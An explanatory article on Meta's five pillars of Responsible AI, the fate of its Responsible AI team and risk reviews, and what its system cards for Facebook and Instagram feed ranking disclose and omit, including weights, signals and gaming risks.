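# Meta's five pillars of Responsible AI and its system cards for Facebook and Instagram ranking

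## The five pillars and what each committed Facebook to

In June 2021, Facebook (renamed Meta that October) described under five headings, its pillars of Responsible AI, how it meant to build and use artificial intelligence. The pillars are Privacy & Security, Fairness & Inclusion, Robustness & Safety, Transparency & Control, and Accountability & Governance. They cover all of the company's AI, from face recognition to hate speech detection, but much of the dispute about them concerns recommender systems, the software that selects and orders what people see on Facebook and Instagram. The transparency pillar later led to "system cards", public documents in which Meta explains how such systems work.

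A recommender system starts with signals, which are pieces of data such as how often a user likes posts by a certain author, or how old a post is. Models use these signals to predict, for example, the probability that the user will like or comment on a post. The system then multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds the results into a relevance score and shows the posts with the highest scores first. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 10 (these and the following numbers are illustrative, not Facebook's). A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a comment scores 0.20 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.40. A second post, with a 30% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a comment, scores 0.35 and appears lower. If the weight of a comment is cut to 5, the first post scores 0.30 and the second 0.325, so their order flips although no prediction has changed. Whoever sets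 the weights therefore has considerable influence over what people see.

At Facebook, this kind of ranking began in advertising. In *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, an MIT Technology Review article, Karen Hao (2021) reports that engineers first trained models to predict who would click on which ad. The News Feed team then used the technique to predict who would like or share which post. Teams tested each new model on a small share of users, she reports, and discarded it if it reduced engagement (such as likes, comments and shares) too much.

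The Responsible AI (RAI) team originated after the public learned in March 2018 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Americans from Facebook. Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had spread machine learning through Facebook's products, to start a group to examine the societal impact of the company's algorithms. The group began with five people as the Society and AI Lab and merged with a data privacy team in 2020 to form Responsible AI.

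In *Facebook's five pillars of Responsible AI*, a blog post of 22 June 2021, Facebook (2021) wrote that two earlier documents had "heavily influenced" the pillars. These were the 2019 AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which Facebook had helped to develop, and the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, written by an expert group convened by the European Commission. Most of the pillars' headings carry over almost unchanged, since both documents include fairness, transparency, robustness and accountability. Both also include the well-being of society as a separate principle. Facebook did not make this a pillar, but it did describe benefiting "people and society" as the RAI team's overall goal.

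### The pillars and their measures

Under Privacy & Security, Facebook's principle was that everyone at the company is responsible for protecting people's data. Its main measure was Privacy Review, an internal process in which staff assess the risks of collecting, using or sharing people's information in a product and look for ways to reduce them. The company also pointed to Opacus, its open-source library for training models with differential privacy, which limits how much anyone inspecting a trained model can tell about whether one person's record went into it. Formally, adding or removing a record may change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε (plus, in practice, a small allowance δ), so a smaller ε means stronger protection. Facebook offered Opacus to outside developers as well, and did not state which of its own products used it, or at what ε.

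Under the fairness principle, Facebook's products should treat everyone fairly and work equally well for all people. Facebook pursued this mainly through Fairness Flow, an internal toolkit dating from 2018. An engineer supplies a model's predictions, the correct labels and the group each person belongs to (by age or gender, say), and the software calculates the model's performance for each group. This should reveal, for example, whether a spam filter flags one group's posts more often than similar posts from everyone else. The labels often come from human reviewers, who may be biased. Fairness Flow can compare their labels with experts' labels to distinguish whether a gap arises because one group's content is harder to judge or because the reviewers apply a different standard to it.

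In an earlier post, of 31 March, Facebook (2021) acknowledged that Fairness Flow cannot analyse every type of model, that it diagnoses problems without resolving them, and that its use was "currently optional". Hao found that none of the teams working directly on News Feed or ads had to run it. The second measure under this pillar, Casual Conversations, is a data set of more than 45,000 videos that researchers can use to check whether vision and audio models are equally accurate across ages, genders, skin tones and lighting conditions.

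The principle for Robustness & Safety was that AI systems should perform to a high standard and behave as intended even under attack. Facebook had set up an AI Red Team to attack its own systems and find their weak points. The team's stated targets were "integrity systems", the AI that helps enforce the content rules, rather than feed ranking. Facebook also had Captum, an open-source library that estimates how much each input feature contributed to a model's output. Developers can use it to find out why a model made an odd prediction, but it is of little use to ordinary users.

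Transparency & Control is the pillar most relevant to ranking. Facebook wanted to be more open about when and how AI systems make decisions that affect users, to make those decisions easier to explain, and to tell people what control they have over them. "Why Am I Seeing This" lets users see why a post or an ad appeared in News Feed. Users could also pick favourite friends and Pages to influence the ranking, or turn off AI-driven personalisation of News Feed. For experts and regulators, the company had opened its Transparency Center website in May 2021, where it promised to publish information about the ranking process, "some of the important signals" and significant changes. It made no promise there about weights, and it reserved the right to protect trade secrets.

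The same pillar included model cards, short documents that each describe one machine-learning model, its intended use and its performance. Instagram's Equity team already used them for integrity systems and aimed to extend them to all Instagram models before the end of 2022. Facebook hoped to eventually feed such internal documentation automatically into explanations and controls for users.

Finally, under Accountability & Governance, Facebook committed to "reliable processes" that would make it answerable for its AI systems and allow people to monitor them and step in. Users could appeal many decisions to take down content and ask for a human review. The Oversight Board, an independent body, heard further appeals and issued binding rulings. Facebook also published quarterly reports on how it enforced its content rules, and the RAI team had begun to develop an AI-specific impact assessment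 to complement the company's existing pre-launch reviews. The appeals covered whether a post stayed up, but Facebook described no way to contest how far down a feed the ranking had placed it.

These measures are of quite different kinds, and it helps to sort them.

| Pillar | Processes already running | Tools and data released | Aims without a date or a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy & Security | Privacy Review | Opacus | Automate the enforcement of privacy decisions "over the next several years" |
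| Fairness & Inclusion | Fairness Flow, optional for teams | Casual Conversations | Extend similar measurement to all AI products |
| Robustness & Safety | AI Red Team | Captum | Add tools to Captum that simulate attacks |
| Transparency & Control | "Why Am I Seeing This"; Transparency Center; model cards for Instagram's integrity systems | None under this heading alone | Turn model documentation into explanations for users |
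| Accountability & Governance | Appeals; Oversight Board; enforcement reports | None | AI impact assessment |

### What an outsider could have tested

Outsiders had few ways to show that Facebook had failed one of its pillars. Facebook set no maximum acceptable gap in error rates between groups. It also did not state what share of the Red Team's attacks a system must withstand, or which products would need an impact assessment. The only aim with a date was to have model cards for every Instagram model, but Facebook classed those cards as internal, so only staff could tell whether Instagram had met it.

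Facebook responded in the post that "standards are still emerging" and that it did not have all the answers, and it argued that nobody can reduce fairness to "a number or a checklist". This argument has some merit. The European Commission had proposed its AI law only two months earlier, and a single limit on error gaps would make little sense for both a spam filter and a camera that follows faces. But a company can publish a target for its own product without an industry standard, and Fairness Flow already produced the kind of figures that such a target would need.

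Three months before the post, Hao criticised the RAI team's priorities, reporting that it concentrated on bias between groups of users because Mark Zuckerberg wanted it to. In August 2018 Donald Trump and other Republicans accused the platforms of suppressing conservatives. Zuckerberg met Quiñonero that September, for the first time since the group's creation, and bias in the content-moderation models became the top priority. Meanwhile, Hao reported, the models that maximised engagement continued to favour misinformation and extreme content, and neither RAI nor any other team had a mandate to change the recommendation models to limit its spread. Ellery Roberts Biddle of Ranking Digital Rights, a nonprofit that studies technology companies, told Hao that the "responsible AI" label depends wholly on what a company decides to care about, and that companies make up the terms they then follow.

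A Facebook spokesperson denied that the company had pursued work on bias to protect its growth or to get ahead of regulation, and told Hao, "We built the Responsible AI team because it was the right thing to do." The company said that work on misinformation belonged to the teams with expertise in each part of the platform. Hao contrasted this with Schroepfer's earlier comment to her that important and ill-defined problems call for a dedicated central team.

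Many of Hao's sources are anonymous former employees, and their account of the leadership's motives is hard for outsiders to check. But the June post supports her on one point, because its measures on ranking give users information and settings without changing what the ranking models optimise for.

Her reporting also shows that a fairness principle settles little when nobody enforces a definition. In its documentation for Fairness Flow, the RAI team used the example of a model that detects misinformation. If conservatives post more misinformation, the team wrote, a fair model flags more conservative posts, and the same goes for liberals. Members of the policy staff under Joel Kaplan, a Facebook vice president, used the opposite test and wanted such models to affect conservatives no more than liberals. If 10 of every 100 posts from one group are false and 5 of every 100 from another, a perfect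 detector flags 10 and 5. To flag only 5 from each, it has to miss half of the first group's false posts. According to a former researcher, Kaplan's staff once blocked a detector of medical misinformation on these grounds. A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied any pattern of such behaviour and declined to comment on the record about the retraining of misinformation models. Many of the incidents, Hao notes, came before teams had adopted Fairness Flow, but the tool would not have prevented them because its guidelines on which definition to use were not binding.

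### What became of the measures

The first team Meta disbanded, in September 2022, was Responsible Innovation, whose work Facebook had cited under two of the pillars. The team was separate from RAI and had a wider brief. In *Breadth & depth*, its founder, Margaret Stewart (2021), compared it to a general practitioner who sees the whole patient early and refers problems to specialists. It ran workshops in which product groups tried to foresee harms, using a list of ten "dimensions" that included autonomy, well-being and constructive discourse. Of everything in the post, this work came closest to covering the missing principle of societal well-being. *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022), a Fortune article drawing on the Wall Street Journal, put the team at around two dozen people. Meta said it remained committed to the team's objectives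 and that most members would move to other roles, though it did not guarantee everyone a job.

*Meta's progress and learnings in AI fairness and transparency* (Meta, 2023), published on 11 January 2023, describes the company's work over the past year. Users had new Show More and Show Less buttons to influence their recommendations, and a Feeds tab with the most recent posts from friends, Pages and groups. A second version of Casual Conversations was in preparation. The most exacting item was the Variance Reduction System for housing ads, a fairness measure with a quantity that somebody could check. It measures, in aggregate, the age, gender and estimated race or ethnicity of the people who see an ad, compares them with the audience the advertiser selected, and adjusts delivery when the two differ widely. Meta built the system as part of a settlement with the US Department of Justice.

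Much of the 2021 list is missing from this account. Meta did not name the five pillars or report on Fairness Flow, the AI Red Team or the AI impact assessment. It also did not mention the deadline for Instagram's model cards, which had passed eleven days earlier. The model cards it cited were for research language models. Staff may have continued the work, but Meta gave the public no way to follow it.

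The RAI team lasted until the following autumn. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Meta (2023) described the five pillars as "core" to its development of AI and wrote that "we continue to invest in our Responsible AI Team". The companies' statements appeared under the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which is dated 27 October. On 18 November Reuters (2023) reported, with confirmation from Meta, that the company was dispersing the team. Most members were to join the generative AI group and some the AI infrastructure group. Meta said it wanted them closer to the development of core products and that they would keep working to prevent harms from AI. That may well be so, and a specialist inside a product group can have more influence than one outside it, but most of the team was to join a group that does not rank the Facebook and Instagram feeds.

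Privacy Review survived, partly for legal reasons, but its character changed. As Allyn and Bond (2025) explain in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, a report for NPR, a 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission requires the company to review its products for privacy. Human evaluators had done nearly all of these reviews, along with the "integrity" reviews that deal with matters such as violent content and falsehoods. In May 2025, Allyn and Bond learned from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, including those for important updates to its algorithms. Manual review would no longer be the default. Instead, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements to meet before launch.

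Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", keeping human expertise for novel and complex issues, and auditing the automated decisions. The documents showed that it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people, which are hard to describe as low-risk. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, accepted that automation could streamline the reviews but warned that too much of it would lower their quality. Krieger said that product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises". Users in the European Union may notice less of the change, because decisions about EU products and data were to stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland.

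The 2025 plan was only partly a reversal, because Facebook had already announced in 2021 that it would automate some enforcement of privacy decisions. The new plan extended automation to making those decisions. In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, reports that Michel Protti, the executive in charge of product compliance and privacy, attributed the cuts to technology that could now handle routine processes. In March 2026 Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta*, described the result as a company-wide Risk Review that handles tens of thousands of cases a year. AI usually makes the first pass, experts check it, and manual work is "the fallback — not the default". Protti called the new reviews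 faster and more accurate but published no error rates for the old or new system.

Meta still uses the pillars, at least as a statement of principle. Four months after it broke up the RAI team, Meta (2024) told a parliamentary inquiry in New South Wales that they guided its work. In March 2026 its web page *About AI at Meta* still listed all five by name and called them "core principles". They play no visible part in Meta's newer reporting on risk. The responsible AI section of its *Human rights report* (2026) relies instead on the 2025 Frontier AI Framework. Unlike the pillars, that framework includes risk thresholds, which cover cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Version 1.1 limits the framework's processes to "Frontier AI specifically", and the thresholds do not address how Facebook and Instagram rank posts.

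## What a system card is, and the 2022 Instagram prototype

The transparency pillar led to a prototype system card for Instagram's feed ranking, which Meta published on 23 February 2022 along with a short technical paper on system cards in general. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, by Procope, Cheema and colleagues, defines a system card as a document that gives an overview of the machine-learning models in a system, details about each of them, and a walkthrough with an example input. Meta uses "system" to mean a group of models and other technologies, some of them not AI, that work together on a task such as ranking posts.

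### Datasets, models, services and systems

The paper builds on three earlier kinds of document, including datasheets and model cards. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern et al., 2018) proposed that every dataset come with an account of why and how its creators collected it, what it contains and what it is suitable for, much as a capacitor comes with a sheet of test results. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) called for a card for each model, with performance figures broken down by groups of people, including combinations such as sex and skin type.

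FactSheets come closest to system cards. Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM designed them in *FactSheets* (2018) for whole AI services, which may contain several models. A speech translation service, for example, needs one model to recognise the words, another to translate them and a third to speak the result. Such a service can be unsafe even if each component is safe. In a FactSheet, the supplier reports its own tests of performance, safety and security, mainly to developers who want to build on the service. Procope and colleagues put less emphasis on tests and wanted a wider readership, from model developers and reviewers to people curious about what shapes their feed. The difference is small, though. *Prescriptive and Descriptive Approaches to Machine-Learning Transparency* (Adkins, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2022), by largely the same Meta team, says that systems combining models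 with human reviewers need "artifacts similar to FactSheets".

AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic now use "system card" differently, to mean a report on tests of a model's capabilities and safety.

Procope and colleagues give two reasons for documenting the system as a whole. First, ranking combines many models with fixed rules and human review, which no model card covers. For example, the weight given to a comment is not part of the model that predicts comments or the one that predicts likes, so someone with accurate cards for both still could not tell which of two posts ranks higher. Second, models use one another's output. One model may turn each photo into a list of numbers (an embedding) that several others take as input, and if it represents some kinds of photo badly, all of their predictions can suffer.

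Meta's announcement, *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), added that the same kind of image classifier may flag harmful content in one system and help recommend posts in another. Outside experts whom the RAI team consulted had also stressed the importance of knowing what later happens to a model's output.

### The card as the paper describes it

A system card opens with an overview page that states the system's purpose, authors and current version and shows how its components fit together in a diagram. From there, readers can open each model's card and a performance summary that includes parts such as human review. A walkthrough then follows an actual input through the system step by step. The card can also let readers change the input and see how the response changes.

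The model cards would matter most to anyone checking Meta's work, because they should contain the error rates for different groups. Being able to change an input would help ordinary readers more. For example, they could lower the number of times a user has liked an author's posts and see how far the next post drops in the ranking, instead of taking Meta's word that this signal matters.

There is some evidence that people want this. In *This is Transparency to Me*, a report for the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, Luria (2022) held two rounds of design sessions with 30 casual social media users. Participants were enthusiastic about designs that let them "play around" with an algorithm. They also wanted specific examples of how a recommendation came about, and disliked general phrases such as "to improve user experiences". The study did not test Meta's card, and 30 people are too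 few to show how common these preferences are. Procope and colleagues report no test with readers, and their only example is a fictional ranking system.

### The Instagram prototype, step by step

In the prototype, Meta (2022) describes the ranking of Instagram Feed roughly as follows:

1. The system gathers posts from accounts the user follows, leaving out ads, and removes those that violate Instagram's guidelines.
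2. Models predict how likely the user is to like or save each post, tap on it or, if it is a video, watch it. They use attributes of the post, such as its age and number of comments, and information such as how often the user interacts with the author.
3. The system combines these probabilities into one score per post, weighing them in the same way for everyone.
4. It repeats the process for shopping posts, videos, reels and hashtags the user follows, and then normalises the scores so that no type of post dominates.
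5. It demotes posts that third-party fact-checkers have identified as misinformation, as well as posts from accounts that have repeatedly shared misinformation.
6. It applies rules for variety, such as showing no more than three posts in a row from the same account.
7. It combines all the posts and delivers them to the feed.

Readers learn things from this that they would not learn from a set of model cards. A false post can have a high predicted chance of a like and still end up low in the feed, because the system demotes it after scoring it. Because of the variety rules, a post's position depends on its neighbours as well as its own score.

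But the card omits the weights used in ranking. Meta writes that a post ranks higher "the more heavily we weigh that action", but readers cannot tell whether a comment counts for twice or twenty times as much as a like. Meta also doesn't explain how far a demoted post falls or how the system normalises scores. Normalisation can matter as much as the weights. As an illustration with invented numbers and an invented method, suppose that reels score 3 on average and photos 0.3, perhaps because the system predicts more actions for reels. Without normalisation, a reel with 2.4 ranks above a photo with 0.36. If the system divides each score by the average for its type, the reel gets 0.8 and the photo 1.2, so the photo ranks first. Other methods would produce a different mix of photos and reels.

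How recency affects ranking is also unclear. Popular Science's *Meta's new 'system cards' make Instagram's AI algorithm a little less mysterious* reported that recent posts get a boost, citing a slideshow that Meta released with the card. The steps in the card include no such boost, and the glossary lists the time of posting only as an example of an attribute. Meta might therefore factor recency into the predictions, add a separate boost, or do both.

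The card also has an exercise in which readers choose one of three hypothetical users, study that person's preferences, put the posts in the order they think suits the person, and compare it with what the system might predict. This is a decent way to teach that ranking depends on a user's past behaviour. It offers less than the walkthrough in the paper, however, because readers change their own guess and not the system's input. They can see that their order differs from the system's without learning which signal or weight caused the difference.

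Meta listed several ways for people to change their feeds. They could mute an account, hide a post so that similar ones would rank lower, or add people to their close friends, whose posts Instagram would prioritise. Two stronger options were not yet generally available. Meta was experimenting with "Favorites" and still working on "Following", a chronological feed of posts from followed accounts. Instagram was also testing explanations of individual posts, which Facebook already offered and a general card cannot give.

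### The limits Meta acknowledged

Meta was fairly open about the weaknesses of system cards. It wrote that its systems change constantly and that, because it keeps testing new versions, a card may not be equally relevant to every reader. It suggested time stamps as a partial remedy and later adopted them. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, a successor to the prototype, is dated 29 June 2026.

*Baseline and Incremental*, a paper by Chen, Wang and other Meta engineers (October 2026), describes a feed that still scores posts with a weighted sum of predictions, as in 2022, but now mixes posts from followed accounts with recommendations. Engineers can add a term to the formula within hours, and they tune the weights continuously. One new term made people open the app more often at launch, but the effect had disappeared after eight weeks of further tuning. In a single week the team also ran six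 experiments, each with four groups of users that received 3% of traffic apiece. In three of the four groups, at least one of the weights under study was zero, so the formula for those users differed from everyone else's. A list of weights could therefore go out of date within weeks, though an outline of the steps can last for years. This is a good reason to date a system card, but a weaker reason to leave the weights out.

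Simplification was another limit. Meta warned that adding or removing a single word can make a technical explanation wrong, and that translation makes this harder. The claim that the system weighs predictions in the same way for everyone shows how this can happen. Chen and colleagues describe a newer term that compares the predicted probability *p* that a viewer shares a post outside Instagram with *b*, the viewer's usual rate of doing so:

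*p* × σ(logit *p* − logit *b*)

Here logit *x* is ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. If two viewers each have a 2% predicted chance of sharing a post, the term is about 0.013 for one who normally shares 1% of posts and about 0.004 for one who normally shares 8%. The formula and weight are the same for both, so the sentence from 2022 would still be literally true of this term. But most readers would take it to mean that equal predictions count equally, and they no longer do.

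Procope and colleagues were also concerned about the manual work and hoped to automate more of it. Experts had to create the diagram and the demonstration largely by hand, and someone would have to revise the card whenever engineers retrained or replaced a model. Gebru and colleagues had rejected automation for datasheets because they thought writing one makes a dataset's creators reflect on what they are doing. The case for automation is stronger with a public card, because its readers mainly need it to be correct and current, although Meta would lose a chance to reconsider its choices.

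### Would disclosure help people game the feed?

Meta's remaining reservation was security. Procope and colleagues warn that malicious actors could use the information in a card to reverse-engineer a system, and Meta wrote in its announcement that it did not want to offer a "playbook". The concern is reasonable but applies much more to some disclosures than to others.

*Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) argues that people can game decision-making algorithms only in a narrow range of situations, even when they know a lot about the algorithms. Whether they can depends on how closely a criterion is tied to what should ideally determine the outcome, how easily people can alter it, and whether altering it leads to a wrong decision.

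Much of what Instagram could disclose looks harmless by these standards. A spammer gains little from learning that the feed favours authors whose posts a user often likes, because the spammer cannot change which posts that user has liked. Someone who knows about the limit of three posts in a row can space posts out, but this does little to undermine a rule meant to ensure variety. Overall error rates are also fairly safe to disclose, since knowing that a classifier misses one violation in twenty does not reveal which one it will miss.

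Comment counts are riskier to disclose, because people can buy comments or beg for them, and a bought comment isn't evidence that anyone likes the post. Meta had already named this signal in the card. If it also published the signal's weight, spammers would learn whether to spend their money on comments or likes. It would be riskiest to release a working copy of a model that detects violations, since a spammer could then rewrite a post until the model stopped flagging it.

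In 2023, Twitter, now X, published the weights in its ranking formula. A reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the original author answered was worth 75. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan considered the formula the most important part of the release. It showed, for example, that negative feedback had a high weight, so users could improve their feeds by marking posts they did not want. Narayanan acknowledged the risk of gaming but noted that platforms can detect it and make their systems more resistant. Twitter had already updated the weights once since the release, so frequent changes need not prevent publication. Twitter withheld even the training code for most of its models that detect violations.

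X left the weights out of its next release, in January 2026, "for security reasons". Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) mentions no incident that prompted this. Users still posted long threads on how to go viral, but one researcher said nobody could have derived their advice from the code. Secrecy evidently does not stop people from trying to game a ranking, though it may make them worse at it. Neither article cites any measurement of whether gaming increased while the weights were public, so this case does not show whether secrecy reduces gaming.

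Economic theory does not settle the question either. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) models firms whose users adapt to their algorithms, and identifies a broad set of conditions under which transparency benefits the firm itself. On Instagram, this might happen if people who learned that saves count for a lot began to write more useful posts.

Meta's later behaviour suggests it worries more about revealing the weights than the formula. Chen and colleagues name many of the predictions, give the exact form of several terms and report which metrics Meta used to approve them, but leave out the values of the weights. If this much is safe to publish where both engineers and spammers can read it, security is a poor reason to leave it out of a system card. Luria wrote in 2022 that there is a "wide gulf" between what platforms disclose and what would be harmful to disclose.

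For the rest, Procope and colleagues proposed giving different audiences different levels of access. Some could assess whether the models are appropriate, while ordinary users would see which of their data the system uses, for what purpose, and how to opt out. This would deal with most of the security problem, because auditors can inspect weights and detection models without revealing them to spammers. In *A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) likewise suggest that auditors could examine internal code and settings and study user data in a controlled environment. They think good audits could provide most of the benefits of open code and data without making either public.

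Spammers could also read the level for ordinary users, so it can include only what is safe for everyone to know, and the public would have to trust the auditors on everything else. Procope and colleagues do not say who would choose the auditors or whether Meta could refuse their requests. The card Meta released in February 2022 was for the general public.

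## The 22 cards of 2023, what they disclose and what they leave out

On 29 June 2023, sixteen months after the Instagram prototype, Meta published 22 system cards, 14 for Facebook and eight for Instagram. The prototype had described a single feed, but the new cards also covered Stories, Reels, search, notifications, comments, Marketplace listings and suggestions of people, Pages and groups.

According to Meta's *Introducing 22 system cards that explain how AI powers experiences* (2023), every card has the same four parts. Each card begins with an overview, then explains in a few steps how the system works and describes how users can customise what they see. The last part, on how the AI "delivers content", lists predictions and some of the signals behind each one. Meta built internal tools to analyse how much each model affects a system, and its engineers helped describe the signals.

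Meta presented only the ten most important prediction models in a system because it had learned that too much technical detail can "obfuscate transparency". That is a fair point about the typical reader, since Facebook Feed alone has over 100 prediction models. But in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram*, Clegg (2023), then Meta's president of global affairs, also announced a longer page for experts alongside the cards. On that page Meta describes about three dozen predictions for posts from a user's own connections on Facebook, sorted into three groups by how well they indicate that a post will be valuable to the user. Meta notes that the system tends to use the top group most. The page has no numbers, and the order within each group is alphabetical, but readers can see that the chance of a share usually matters more than the chance of a donation to a fundraiser. Clegg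 announced no such page for Instagram.

The cards make a weaker claim than the blog post did. Each card introduces its list as "some of the significant predictions", so readers can't be sure that it is the top ten.

In *New Features and Additional Transparency Measures* (August 2023), Clegg counted the cards among Meta's measures for the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union law that requires platforms to explain their recommender systems. By April 2026, Meta's index listed 30 cards, including all 22 subjects from 2023. The additions were one card each for Facebook Dating, Instagram comments and the Threads feed, and five for Horizon, Meta's virtual reality platform.

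Meta has not maintained all the cards equally well. The cards for the main Facebook and Instagram feeds date from June 2026, but Meta's *Instagram Notifications AI system* dates from December 2024. Meta's *Instagram Threads Feed AI system*, from March 2025, describes one signal as "This feature captures the current page size of the Text Post App feed". "Text Post App" is apparently an internal name for Threads, but the card does not explain it. Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system* lists one prediction twice, so its ten entries describe nine predictions. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* includes "An embedding to represent the viewer" among its signals. This may be accurate, but it doesn't tell people which of their data went into the embedding.

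### Instagram Feed in June 2026

The card for Instagram Feed, which Meta updated on 29 June 2026, covers posts from accounts the user follows. It describes four steps. First, the system gathers these posts and removes those that break the rules. Second, a lightweight model selects about 700 of them, and "certain integrity processes" reduce the distribution of problematic content. Third, larger models make predictions. Fourth, the system calculates a relevance score for about 500 posts and orders them by score, but also tries to keep a balanced mix of content types. The card does not explain what happens to the other 200 or so.

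Ten predictions follow. The table gives each of them with one of its listed signals.

| What the system predicts | One of the signals on the card |
|---|---|
| Swiping through a whole carousel (a post with several images) | How many of its cards the user views |
| Enjoying the post | Whether the user likes, comments on or reshares it |
| Skipping the post | Whether it is a photo, video or carousel |
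| Time on the author's profile after seeing the post | Whether the user visits the profile after seeing the post |
| Sharing the post in a direct message | Whether the user opens the share sheet and selects someone |
| Time on the post | How long the user spends on it |
| Skipping the first post in the feed | How much time the user spends on it |
| Spending more than 10 seconds on the first post | Whether the viewing time reaches 10 seconds |
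| Turning the sound on | Whether the user turns the sound on while watching |
| The first post keeping the user in the feed | Time in the rest of the session |

Four of the ten predictions estimate time spent on the post, on the author's profile, on the first post and in the rest of the session. Two more predict skipping, which is close to the opposite of time spent. Meta usually cites likes and comments when it explains ranking, but here they have no prediction of their own and appear only as signs that a user enjoyed a post.

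Predictions about time spent were already prominent in 2023. Platformer's *Meta's Nick Clegg on how AI is reshaping the feed* quotes three predictions from that year's Instagram Feed card, including the chance that a user will spend more than 15 seconds in the session and the time they will spend on the next two posts. Gizmodo quotes a fourth, the chance that a user will spend little time on a post and not interact with it. The subject has barely changed in 2026, but none of the four predictions appears in the same words.

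Platformer concluded that the cards show how Meta works to keep people in its apps for long periods. Clegg replied that it was unfair to suggest Meta only wants to keep people "doomscrolling forever", since it also surveys users and measures their satisfaction with the app over longer periods. But Meta does value the extra time. It told investors that time on Instagram grew by double digits in the second quarter of 2026 and credited its recommendations, according to The Next Web's *Meta says its AI is making you spend more time on Instagram*.

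The card can't settle this disagreement because it shows that Meta predicts time spent, but not how much that prediction counts in the final score. It also doesn't specify which predictions raise a post's ranking and which lower it. A predicted skip presumably lowers it, and on the longer Facebook page Meta does mark a few predictions, such as the chance that a user will report a post, as reducing the post's distribution.

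### Signals that come too late

More strangely, the right-hand column of the table includes signals that are not available until after the prediction is made. Instagram ranks a video before the user watches it, so there is no data yet on whether they will turn the sound on. Yet the card lists turning the sound on as a signal "influencing" the prediction that they will do so. Nine of the ten predictions have at least one signal of this kind, and the exception is skipping.

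The likely explanation is that Meta has mixed up two types of data. Engineers train a model on many past cases, each consisting of what the system knew before the user saw a post (the inputs) and what the user then did (the outcome). Once in use, the model has only the inputs and estimates the outcome. The card seems to list both as signals. A few entries might instead refer to an earlier viewing of the same post, but that reading hardly fits the entries about sound or the first post of a session.

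Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, which has the same date and covers posts from accounts the user does not follow, shows what the entry could have included. For an almost identical prediction about sound, it lists how often the user turned on audio on other posts, how often other people turned it on for this post, how often the user looped other videos and how long they spent on them. Users can learn from this that Instagram tracks their sound habits and uses them to choose videos. The Instagram Feed card lists only three signals for its prediction: the outcome itself, whether the post is a video and whether it is a recommended post. Only one signal in that whole card, taps on the reshare button in the last 28 days, counts the user's behaviour over a stated period.

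The signal "whether the post is a recommended post" is also odd. It appears under six of the ten predictions, although Meta writes that a different AI system handles suggested content. If the models scored only posts from followed accounts, the answer would always be no and the signal would have no effect. Perhaps the same models score both kinds of post, in which case the systems described in the two cards are less separate than Meta suggests.

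The section on controls has a similar gap. Most entries are clear. Users can mute or unfollow an account, hide a post, add favourites, or choose "Following" to see the newest posts first. Meta also lists "Share" as a way to customise the feed, but explains only how to share a post, not how sharing affects later ranking.

### What changed since the prototype

The 2026 card gives more detail about predictions than the prototype, Meta's 2022 *Instagram Feed Ranking System Card*, but less about rules. The prototype mentioned a few actions, such as likes and saves, but did not list the signals for each or disclose how many posts the system considers. Meta was still working on the chronological feed then, and it is now one of the controls.

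On the other hand, the card describes four steps instead of the prototype's seven. It replaces the limit of three posts in a row from one account with a "balanced mix of content types". It no longer mentions normalising scores between types of post, or says that the system combines predictions in the same way for everyone. The prototype also had a diagram of nine components, including a library of "boosts" that raised posts because of their timing or the user's preferences, for example around holidays or for close friends. Meta may have dropped some of these parts from the system, or only from the card.

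The change in fact-checking matters most to the public. The 2026 card refers only to "integrity processes" and no longer mentions the demotion of posts that fact-checkers have rated false, so readers cannot tell from it whether Meta still demotes them. Clegg argued in 2023 that Meta must be careful about disclosing signals that would help people get around its defences. That is a reason to withhold how a classifier detects a bad post, but it hardly applies to the demotion rule, which Meta had already made public in 2022.

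### What the cards leave out

The most consequential omission is the weights. Meta (2023) published the form of the score for Explore, Instagram's page of recommended posts, in an article for engineers:

Score = a × P(click) + b × P(like) − c × P(see less) + …

Each P is a predicted probability, and a, b and c are the weights. Meta explained that its engineers can tune the weights to explore trade-offs between measures of engagement. They look for a combination that "maximizes our goals" without hurting other important metrics.

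Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system predicts only likes and private shares and scores posts with a weighted sum.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a private share | Score with weights 1 and 1 | Score with weights 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Post B ranks above post A once the weight of a private share exceeds 3. A company that wanted people to send each other more posts could raise that weight, and users would see a different feed. The system card would stay the same because the predictions and their signals would not have changed.

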